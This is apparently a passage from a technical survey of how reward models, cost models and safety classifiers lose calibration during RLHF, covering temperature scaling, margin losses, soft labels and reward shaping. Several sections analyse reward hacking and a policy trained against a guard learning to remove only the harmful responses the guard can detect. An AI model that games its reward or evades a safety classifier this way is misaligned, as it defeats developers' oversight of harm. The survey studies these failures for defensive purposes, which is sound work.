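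No published work seems to measure a cost model's calibration on the responses of a policy training against it. Studies often evaluate the trained policy with a cost model instead of people. For example, *BeaverTails* (2023) shows lower cost scores after Safe RLHF, but those scores came from a fixed cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to establish, with statistical confidence, that the policy stays within its cost limit. That cost also comes from a learned model, so any guarantee applies to the model's score and not directly to harm.

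*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a rare human check of a cost model's safety ratings. On 1,000 prompts, a Safe RLHF cost model rated 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, and reviewers judged 8 of those unsafe (8.5%). For a policy trained with the paper's own method, the cost model rated 230 responses as safe, and reviewers judged 13 of those unsafe (5.7%). The samples are too small to distinguish these error rates. The rates also cover only responses that the cost model rated safe, and they don't show whether its errors grew during training.

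### When harmful texts become rarer

Successful safety training makes harmful responses rarer, which can make a harm classifier miscalibrated even if it still distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones as well as before.

Suppose a harm classifier flags 90% of harmful texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are harmful, it flags 900 harmful texts and 180 harmless ones, so 83% of the flagged texts are harmful. If only 50 of the 10,000 are harmful, it flags 45 harmful texts and 199 harmless ones, so 18% of the flagged texts are harmful, even though the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates have not changed.

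Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write π for the share of texts that are harmful. For a text with score s,

log-odds of harm = log [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

If harmful texts still get the same range of scores as before, and so do harmless texts, then the first term stays the same and only the second changes. The correction is therefore an offset that is equal for every text:

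log (0.005 / 0.995) − log (0.10 / 0.90) = −5.3 + 2.2 = −3.1

Applied to the flagged texts, this offset turns 83% into 18%, as it should. Temperature scaling can't do the same job:

| Original probability | With an offset of −3.1 | With a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0, so changing the temperature leaves that probability at 0.50. A temperature above 1 raises every probability below 0.50, although they should all fall.

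A developer can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. If blocking is worthwhile when the true probability of harm is at least 0.25, the threshold on the uncorrected score should rise from 0.25 to 0.88.

LLaDA-Guard's probabilities depend explicitly on π, the share of texts that are unsafe. The classifier estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe. Its score is the log of the ratio of these two likelihoods, the first term of Bayes' rule. Lek and colleagues convert this score into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. If only 0.5% are unsafe, a text given a probability of 0.90 should instead get 0.04.

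The same effect probably contributes to the differences between benchmarks. The benchmarks Liu and colleagues used include HarmBench, where all the prompts are harmful, and ToxicChat, where 13% are. Llama-Guard, which often misses harmful prompts, had an ECE of 68.1% on HarmBench and 11.0% on ToxicChat.

To apply the correction, a developer needs to know the new harmful share. Shire and Kim cite methods by Saerens and colleagues and by Lipton and colleagues for adjusting a classifier to this kind of change. One approach estimates the harmful share, π, from the share of texts that the guard flags, f. In the example, f = 0.9π + 0.02(1 − π), so π = (f − 0.02) / 0.88. This needs no new labels, but when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate, because most flags are then false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, a real share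 of 0.5% would be estimated as 1.07%.

The offset also assumes that the remaining harmful texts are as easy to detect as the old ones. That is plausible if the harmful share falls because fewer users make harmful requests. It is much less plausible if the policy was trained to lower the guard's score, because that training would mainly remove the harmful responses the guard can detect.

For a single prompt, exact optimisation against a score changes how common each score is but not how likely a response with that score is to be harmful. Suppose such training leaves only 12 flagged responses in 10,000. The harmful share falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the table compares this with an equal fall caused by fewer harmful requests:

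| | Before | Fewer harmful requests | Training against the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all texts | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Harmful texts that the guard flags | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Flagged texts that are harmful | 83% | 36% | 83% |
| Unflagged texts that are harmful | 1.1% | 0.13% | 1.1% |

The offset is exactly right when there are fewer harmful requests. But when the model is trained against the guard, the old probabilities are still correct, and a developer who applied the offset would think unflagged responses were about nine times safer than they are.

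Real training probably falls between these extremes. If the fall from 53.08% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF were purely a change in the harmful share, the scores would need an offset of −3.8, and a response with a stated probability of 0.50 would have a 2% chance of being harmful. If the fall came purely from training against the cost model, 0.50 would still be right. To find out which is closer, a developer would have to label some of the new policy's responses, including ones with low scores.

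## What can temperature scaling repair?

Once a developer has labelled some responses, the cheapest correction for an overconfident scorer is temperature scaling. It divides every logit or score gap z by one constant T, so the stated probability becomes

p = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

### Fitting the temperature

The developer tries different values of T on held-out labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss. Suppose a reward model gives half of the held-out pairs a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 6. These gaps correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.998, but annotators agree with the model on only 65% and 85% of the pairs, respectively. The loss is lowest at T = 3.4, which changes the probabilities to 0.64 and 0.85.

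At the best T, the slope of the loss is zero. With y = 1 if the label agrees and 0 if not, this means

Σ zᵢ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢ / T)) = 0

One parameter can reduce only this weighted sum of errors to zero. The individual errors are also small in the example because the model was overconfident by a similar factor at both gaps (3.2 and 3.5).

Platt scaling, p = σ(az + b), also has an offset b. For a pair of responses the offset has to be zero, since swapping the responses changes the sign of z and should turn p into 1 − p. Platt scaling of a Bradley–Terry model is therefore temperature scaling with T = 1/a. For a harm classifier the offset is useful, for instance when harmful texts become rarer.

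Temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores or move a probability across 0.5. In the earlier best-of-n example, the scorer gave correct probabilities for 99% of responses but scored the remaining 1% at 0.99, when only 40% of them were good. Even with unlimited labels from the reference policy, the T that minimises log loss is 2.6. It lowers the 0.99 scores to 0.86, which is still far too high, and lowers the 0.80 scores, which were correct, to 0.63. The ECE rises from 0.6% to 2.0% because a few very confident mistakes add more to log loss than many small ones.

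Under best-of-100 selection, the same T reduces the ECE only from 37% to 35%. Refitting T on labelled winners doesn't help much either, because the loss is lowest as T goes to infinity, which gives every response a probability of 0.5.

### What dividing by T does to optimisation

Because the order of the scores stays the same, AUROC doesn't change and best-of-n sampling picks the same response. Training on the KL-regularised objective does change, but only in a way that the developer could have achieved without any labels:

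E[r / T] − β KL = (1/T) (E[r] − βT KL)

Dividing the reward by T has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by T, because the two objectives differ only by a constant factor of 1/T. With β = 0.05, a temperature of 3 acts like β = 0.15. If one response scores 0.3 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(6), or about 400, without scaling and by exp(2), or about 7, with it. But a developer who tunes β by checking the resulting policies will end up with the same policy either way.

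In standard GRPO, even this effect disappears, because subtracting the mean of the group's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation cancels T. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

All this assumes that the reward is the score itself. If the developer instead divides a logit by T and uses the probability σ(z/T) as the reward, T also changes the relative sizes of the gaps. At T = 1, logits of 0, 2 and 6 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998, so going from 2 to 6 raises the reward about a third as much as going from 0 to 2. At T = 3, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.66 and 0.88, so the second step raises the reward more than the first, and correcting the overconfidence has strengthened the policy's incentive to reach extreme logits.

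Temperature scaling is most useful when a decision depends on the predicted probability. Suppose blocking a text is worthwhile if the true probability of harm is at least 0.25. If a classifier needs a T of 3, the developer should block every text with an uncorrected probability above 0.036. At a threshold of 0.5, the correction changes no decisions. Temperature scaling also helps when comparing or combining scorers. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score, the one with the larger scale dominates the total. Dividing each score by its own T puts both on the scale of log-odds, which can change which response has the highest total.

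Temperature scaling can also change the ranking of solutions within a single scorer that averages probabilities over the steps of a solution. Suppose one solution has step probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, and another has 0.70 and 0.60. The second has the slightly higher average, 0.65 against 0.645. At a temperature of 3, the averages become 0.63 for the first and 0.55 for the second, so best-of-n sampling would now pick the first.

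### Within one dataset and across several

The best results for temperature scaling come from tests without shift. Hu used six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Hu fitted the temperature T on a random half of the texts, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The average T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At T = 9, a stated probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

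Temperature scaling changed none of the models' decisions. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones. It also did not change which texts a human should review. If reviewers take the half with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the remaining half is 8% for Gemma-2-9B and 33% for Llama, with or without scaling.

Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118 but was still the highest of the six, probably because Llama's main fault is a bias towards flagging, which needs an offset to correct. The right offset would depend on the wording of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters of the two answer options, Llama's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%.

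In a harder test of temperature scaling, Liu and colleagues fitted T for each guard model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless ones resemble harmful ones, and then used it on all their other datasets. Averaged over the guards, the ECE fell only from 21.1% to 20.5% on prompts and from 21.3% to 19.8% on responses. On one set of prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts lowered it to 19.9%.

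The results for different response models are the most relevant to policy-induced shift. With the XSTest temperature, Llama-Guard's ECE was 8.9% on responses from Llama 2 and 46.9% on responses from Solar, a gap almost as large as before scaling.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard a blank text, records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides the guard's later probabilities by them. After rescaling the results to sum to 1, this amounts to adding an offset to the logit:

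corrected log-odds = log-odds for the text − log-odds for a blank text

Correcting for each guard's output on a blank prompt lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, and for four of them it did better than temperature scaling. WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 5.3 to every harm logit, which raises a 1% probability of harm to 67%.

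For classifying responses, temperature scaling usually worked better than contextual calibration. It lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine guards, whereas contextual calibration raised it for seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that contextual calibration did worse because a blank text is a poor way to estimate a guard's bias when the input is a whole exchange between a user and a model.

A third method, batch calibration, estimates the offset from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled texts. It works badly when most of the batch really is harmful or safe. On a set of prompts that were all harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. It would be risky after safety training, because it could treat a real fall in harmful responses as bias in the guard and adjust the scores to hide it.

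### One correction in five domains

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests how well a Platt correction transfers to other kinds of task. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted it on mathematics answers for both FuturixAI's judge and the simpler judge based on next-token probabilities. They then applied it without changes to answers in four other domains, with 1,024 answers in each. These are the ECEs before and after:

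| Domain | FuturixAI judge, before | After | Next-token probabilities, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for fitting) | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

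The correction improved the FuturixAI judge's scores in all four new domains but made the next-token probabilities worse in all four. The judge's correction was almost purely a downward offset, and it probably helped everywhere because the scores were too high in every domain. The next-token probabilities needed a slope of 0.72 as well as an offset, and the errors these corrected were apparently specific to mathematics. A developer who had tested only on mathematics would have seen a large improvement in both judges and could not have told which correction would transfer.

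Code remained difficult even for the better judge. When its original score was above 0.9, the answer was right only 74% of the time, compared with 87% to 94% in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a model that reads code without running it can't detect an unusual case that fails a hidden test. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, but it could not identify which high-scoring answers would fail.

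### Would a more flexible correction do better?

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so a natural response to these failures is a more flexible curve. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed success rate in its bin. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases as the score rises. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with temperature scaling for a process reward model, which scores partly written solutions.

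They trained the model on 80% of a dataset of problems with images and fitted each correction on the other 20%. To label a partial solution, they had the language model InternVL3-8B complete it 16 times and counted the successes. They then tested on four other benchmarks, with solutions from the same language model. The table also includes two methods that deal with uncertainty more directly, and gives averages over the four benchmarks:

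| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.260 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 0.237 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 0.279 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.126 | 0.123 | 56.8% |

The flexible curves did little or no better than a single temperature, so the number of parameters was probably not the problem. All three simple corrections depend only on the original score, so two partial solutions with the same score get the same corrected score. Quantile regression retrains the model's output layer to predict a range for the success rate. BayesianPRM, the researchers' own method, combines 20 predictions, giving more weight to reliable predictions and to low ones. Both methods can therefore treat two solutions with the same original score differently.

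An uncorrected model trained on the whole dataset had an ECE of 0.257, lower than any of the three simple corrections achieved. But that model had more training data, and Qiao and colleagues don't report an uncorrected model trained on only 80% of the dataset, so the result doesn't prove that the corrections made calibration worse.

### Transformations that do change the policy

Other transformations of the reward keep the order of responses but change the gaps between their scores unevenly, which can change the policy even if the developer tunes β. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace each score with a percentile. For each training prompt, they draw 100 responses from the reference policy and score them. The reward for a new response is the share of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting half.

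Converting scores to percentiles is called calibration here, but it uses no labels. A reward of 0.99 means the response outscored 99% of the reference policy's responses, not that it has a 99% chance of being good. Temperature scaling beforehand would make no difference, because percentiles depend only on the order of the scores. Percentiles also put every prompt on the same scale, which a single temperature can't do. Once a response outscores all 100 reference responses, its reward is 1, and raising its score further doesn't increase the reward.

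In experiments by Balashankar and colleagues, policies trained on percentiles won more comparisons at a given KL divergence than policies from competing methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about as many on summaries. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the comparisons. The researchers also report that training on percentiles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without giving better responses.

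*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a sigmoid instead. The reward is σ(r − r_ref), the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the new response, with score r, to a response from the reference policy, with score r_ref. This reward rises fastest when the two scores are about the same, as they are at the start of training, and levels off below 1.

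Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on different versions of the reward, and another language model compared the results with the original policy, adjusting for length. The policy trained on raw scores won only 0.1% of comparisons after one pass through the data, so training had made it much worse than the original. The policy trained on the sigmoid reward won 70.8%.

Linear rescaling produced a win rate of 0.03% when the scores were divided by their running standard deviation and 67.0% when they were divided by their running range. The range is much larger than the standard deviation, so dividing by it probably had an effect similar to using a much larger β. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, which is consistent with this explanation.

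Some of the sigmoid's benefit may come from stabilising training rather than from making the scores more accurate. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO's critic to predict and destabilise training. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues also report that the reward model's implied preference probabilities matched the actual win rate well until reward hacking began.

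The best-of-n example shows how these transformations can limit overoptimisation. Suppose a reward model scores the three groups of responses at 0, 1.4 and 4.6, which are the log-odds of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99. For each version of the reward, the table gives the highest share of good responses that exact KL-regularised training can reach at any β. The reference policy's share is 0.53.

| Reward | Extra reward for a score of 1.4 | Extra reward for a score of 4.6 | Highest share good |
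|---|---|---|---|
| Score, at any temperature | 1.39 | 4.60 | 0.54 |
| Sigmoid of score / 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sigmoid of score | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Percentile | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Extra reward here means reward above that of a response with a score of 0. Since β sets the overall strength of optimisation, only the ratio between the two groups' extra rewards matters. With the raw score, the overrated group gets 3.3 times as much extra reward as the good group, so the policy moves towards it early. The sigmoid lowers this ratio to 1.6, and percentiles lower it to 1.1. Fitting a temperature before applying the sigmoid gives a ratio of 2.7, which undoes most of the sigmoid's reduction.

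Percentiles work well here because the overrated responses are rare and so occupy a narrow range at the top. If they made up 30% of the reference policy's responses, the range would be much wider. For policies that will later go through best-of-n sampling, Balashankar and colleagues also use a version in which the reward grows exponentially with the percentile. This version raised win rates in best-of-4 sampling by up to 8% compared with the best competing method, but in this example it would bring the ratio back up to 1.7.

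Neither the sigmoid nor the percentile makes the scores more accurate. Only 40% of the responses in the top group are good, whichever of these rewards is used, and the group still has the highest reward under all of them except isotonic regression. With a small enough β, the policy would produce almost no responses from outside this group. Best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses as before.

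Isotonic regression does better because it uses labels. Its fitted curve can't decrease, so it gives the top two groups the same value, 0.76, their combined share of good responses. The policy then gets no extra reward for producing the overrated responses. But this requires enough labels from the top group, whose responses are rare under the reference policy.

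## Do margin-aware losses make reward scores more trustworthy?

Temperature scaling rescales a reward model's scores after training. A margin instead changes the loss that produces the scores:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Adding a margin of m to the Bradley–Terry loss gives a score gap of m the same loss, 0.69, that a gap of 0 has without the margin. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score further above the rejected one's. Margins have long been used in classification, and Meta applied one to reward models in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models of that name. Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, and clearer preferences got larger margins.

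### What Llama 2 found

Meta's researchers tried a small and a large set of margins for their helpfulness reward model and compared both with the plain loss:

| Annotators' rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
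| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margins helped most on clear pairs and slightly hurt accuracy on the closest ones. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. Meta's researchers considered clear pairs the most important for improving the policy, so they may have thought this tradeoff worthwhile.

The margins also made the scores more extreme, splitting them into a high and a low cluster. The large margins split them more sharply, and the researchers recommended future work on calibration because PPO can be sensitive to such changes. *Llama 2* also describes its reward models as well calibrated, but the evidence is a comparison of average scores with people's ratings on a seven-point scale. That can show that better responses get higher scores, but not that a given score gap correctly predicts how often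 people prefer the higher-scoring response.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the training data grew.

### What a margin does to probabilities

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses with probability p, and the training data contain many labels for the pair. If the first response's score is Δ higher, the average loss is

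−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m)

Setting the slope to zero gives the best gap:

p / (1 − p) = σ(Δ + m) / σ(m − Δ)

Without a margin, the right-hand side is exp(Δ), so the best gap is the log-odds of the preference and σ(Δ) equals p. With p = 0.75 and m = 1, the best gap is 1.78 instead of 1.10, and the model predicts 0.86 instead of 0.75. Here are the predictions for other preferences:

| True preference | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
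|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A fixed margin makes a reward model overconfident even with unlimited data, adding to the overconfidence from hard labels. With a margin of 3, the model's scores imply near-unanimous agreement on a pair that splits annotators 60–40. Close pairs also become more common as a policy improves. As Llama 2 improved, Meta's annotators more often rated pairs of its responses as negligibly different.

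The order of the two responses is still correct, and a developer who knows m could recover p by putting the gap back into the formula. But this only works if every pair has the same margin. If the margin depends on an annotator's rating, the developer doesn't know which margin applies to a new, unrated pair.

A fixed margin can also make the best score gaps for different pairs inconsistent. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, which fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. With a margin of 1, the gaps that minimise the loss for each pair are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. No set of scores can produce all three, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.56. The fitted scores then depend on the policy that wrote the responses, as they do when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

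### When the strength of a preference helps

Margins based on ratings contain information that hard labels lack. Suppose ten pairs differ only in length, so a reward model must assign the same score difference, Δ, between the longer and shorter response in each pair. Annotators find the longer response negligibly better in six pairs and significantly worse in the other four.

With the plain loss, the best Δ is log(6/4), or 0.41, so the longer response scores higher. With Llama 2's large margins, the best Δ is −0.48, and the shorter response scores higher. The model then ranks four pairs correctly instead of six, but those four are the important ones. However, its probability is worse, because it predicts that people prefer the longer response 38% of the time, while 60% of the labels favour it.

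A developer can also use the rating as a weight that multiplies the plain loss for each pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests such a baseline with weights of 1, 3 and 10. If all the labels for a pair have the same weight, the best gap for that pair is still its log-odds, so the weight does not build in overconfidence as a margin does. But in the length example, weights of 1 and 10 would give a Δ of log(6/40), or −1.9, which is even further from the share of labels.

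Ratings of preference strength are also unreliable, because annotators who agree on which response is better may disagree about how much better it is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger. The score gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one.

They tested this with DPO, in which the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, where AI-generated ratings supplied the true strength of each preference. A larger reward model, UltraRM, judged the trained policies:

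| Loss | Accuracy | Correlation with true strength | Win rate against no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.29 | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Ratings as weights | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Inferred margin, all preferences used equally | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Inferred margin, random comparisons | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

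The fixed margin improved neither accuracy nor the correlation with true preference strength, as expected, because it contains no information about the pair. The most accurate model did not produce the best policy. It gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones. Strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two in random comparisons, which probably explains why the version that used random comparisons did better.

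These results support using preference strength to train a policy, though UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of comparisons. The results don't show that the implied probabilities are right, because the new labels indicate which gap should be larger, not what share of people prefer either response.

### Margins computed by the model

Some methods avoid extra labels by computing the margin from the reward model itself. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts it to the model's confidence in its rewards. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed the Act-Adaptive Margin for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model can still predict text, and the margin is

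m = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

where π is the probability that the reward model, acting as a language model, gives to each response. An extra term in the loss preserves its ability to predict text.

Unlike a Llama 2 margin, this one changes sign if the label is reversed. If the text probabilities are held fixed, the best score gap between responses y₁ and y₂ is therefore

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) + log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)

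In effect, each response gets a bonus for being likely text. If 75% of people prefer y₁ but the log-probability of y₂ is 2 nats higher, the reward gap is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, and the model ranks y₂ first. So this kind of margin can distort the ranking as well as the probabilities.

It can still help when there are too few labels to learn the right scores, because what a language model finds likely contains information about quality. Fang, Lin and colleagues trained two reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, each on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs. One judged whether a response fitted what the character should know, and the other how attractive the portrayal was. The table shows how often they agreed with human labels:

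| Quality and characters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Act-Adaptive Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, characters in the training data | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Knowledge, new characters | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Attractiveness, characters in the training data | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Attractiveness, new characters | 52.0% | 59.2% |

The plain models were hardly better than chance on new characters. Gains were smaller on general tasks, with about 80,000 training pairs. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 66.8% to 68.1% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Margins chosen by GPT-4o gave 88.2% on RewardBench and 66.2% on JudgeBench.

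Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, reverse Llama 2's rule by giving larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart. Their margin grows when two responses are similar in meaning and when the model's current score gap is small. It also depends on other responses in the same training batch. This could teach the model subtle differences, but people often disagree about similar responses, so the largest margins may go to pairs whose correct score gaps are smallest.

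With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, APLOT scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1. The figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain.

### Tests on optimised policies

Li, Feng and colleagues also tested their APLOT reward model under best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405 and a larger "gold" reward model as the judge. The gold score levelled off or fell after about 2 nats of KL divergence (n = 19) with several other reward models, but kept rising with APLOT until the test ended at 5 nats.

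This is good evidence that APLOT ranked high-scoring responses better, at least by the gold model's standard. The gold model and the preference data used to train APLOT both came from the Skywork project, so the two models may share mistakes. Best-of-n sampling would also have given the same result if every gap between scores had been ten times too large.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Its average score over nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with APLOT's rewards and to 56.9 with a Skywork reward model's. Fang, Lin and colleagues used their reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B on preferences. Its average score on CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark, rose from 3.25 to 3.58 with the Act-Adaptive Margin and to 3.26 with the plain loss.

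Margins can therefore make a reward model more useful, but none of these studies reports calibration error on any responses, including those from an optimised policy.

### Losses that restrain score gaps

Other losses aim to keep reward gaps small instead of widening them. The most direct approach replaces hard labels with soft ones, such as the share of annotators who chose each response. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability equals that share.

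Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recommend soft labels with the Brier score as the loss. If human votes are unavailable, they suggest asking an AI judge for its confidence, but they don't test the proposal. The soft labels probably matter more than the choice of loss, because both the Brier score and the usual log loss are lowest when the predicted probability matches the soft label, whereas with a single hard label both keep falling as the reward gap widens.

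The Brier loss is less sensitive to confident mistakes than the log loss. If the labelled winner's score is 6 points below the loser's, the gradient is about 0.005, compared with almost 1 for the log loss. This limits the influence of noisy labels but also makes the reward model's real mistakes slow to correct.

Label smoothing needs no extra votes. It treats every label as, say, 90% certain, which has the same average effect as flipping 10% of labels at random. A penalty on score size instead adds a cost that grows with the gap, such as 0.05Δ². The focal loss in *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the predicted probability of the labelled choice, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. The table shows the probability at which each loss is lowest:

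| Loss | One label | Many labels, 75% agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss or Brier loss | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Log loss with a margin of 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Size penalty of 0.05Δ² | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Label smoothing and the size penalty keep the reward gap finite when a pair has only one label, as most do, but they make the model underconfident where data are plentiful. Neither method separates pairs with a fluke label from pairs with a unanimous preference, so the model gives both kinds of pair the same probability.

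Smoothing does not reliably improve the ranking either. In the comparison by Li, Feng and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 61.1% but raised it on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 69.1% to 71.9%.

### Does a finite gap prevent overoptimisation?

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* makes a stronger claim for its loss. Its reward model reads several example comparisons, called demonstrations, before scoring a response, so a user can change its preferences without retraining it. For each pair it predicts a distribution over the preference probability z, not just a single value. This is a Beta distribution with mean μ, the sigmoid of the score gap, and concentration τ, which is higher when the model is more certain. The loss is

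−E[log z] + λ(N) KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

The first term favours the labelled winner. The second penalises distance from a uniform distribution, with a weight λ(N) = λ/N that falls as the number of demonstrations, N, rises. The paper proves that the loss has a single minimum, at

μ = (1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N))

This amounts to counting the label as 1/λ(N) votes and adding one imaginary vote for each response. With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, the label counts as 10 votes and μ is 0.92. With eight demonstrations, it counts as 80 votes and the score gap is still finite, at 4.4, but μ is 0.988, which is near certainty from a single label.

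In the paper's experiments with 32 demonstrations, the penalty reduced the reported ECE from 0.25 to 0.10. The researchers measured this ECE in an unusual way, by reversing a share of the demonstrations and checking whether the model reversed its choices on the same share of test pairs. A low error therefore shows that the model's choices change in proportion to the share of demonstrations reversed, but not that its probabilities match how often people prefer a response.

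The paper concludes that its theorem rules out overoptimisation, by which it means preference probabilities converging to 1. The theorem does rule this out for a training pair at the minimum, but it doesn't rule out overoptimisation in the sense used by Gao and colleagues, which concerns the policy's true reward.

The theorem treats each training pair separately and does not cover new responses, where the gaps can still grow much wider than in training. A finite gap can also favour the worse response. If the label was a fluke, the same formula gives the worse response a probability of 0.988. Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor, as temperature scaling does, has no effect on best-of-n sampling.

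For reinforcement learning, the paper multiplies each response's score by a positive measure of confidence, so the ranking of responses can depend on the arbitrary zero point of the score scale. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 2 and confidences of 3 and 1. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so the first answer ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes neither the gap between them nor the training loss, but the rewards become −6 and −1, so the second answer ranks higher.

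The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, with eight demonstrations and no KL penalty on the policy. These are the resulting accuracies on MATH500:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Answer key | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 51.4% |
| Variational model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Variational model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

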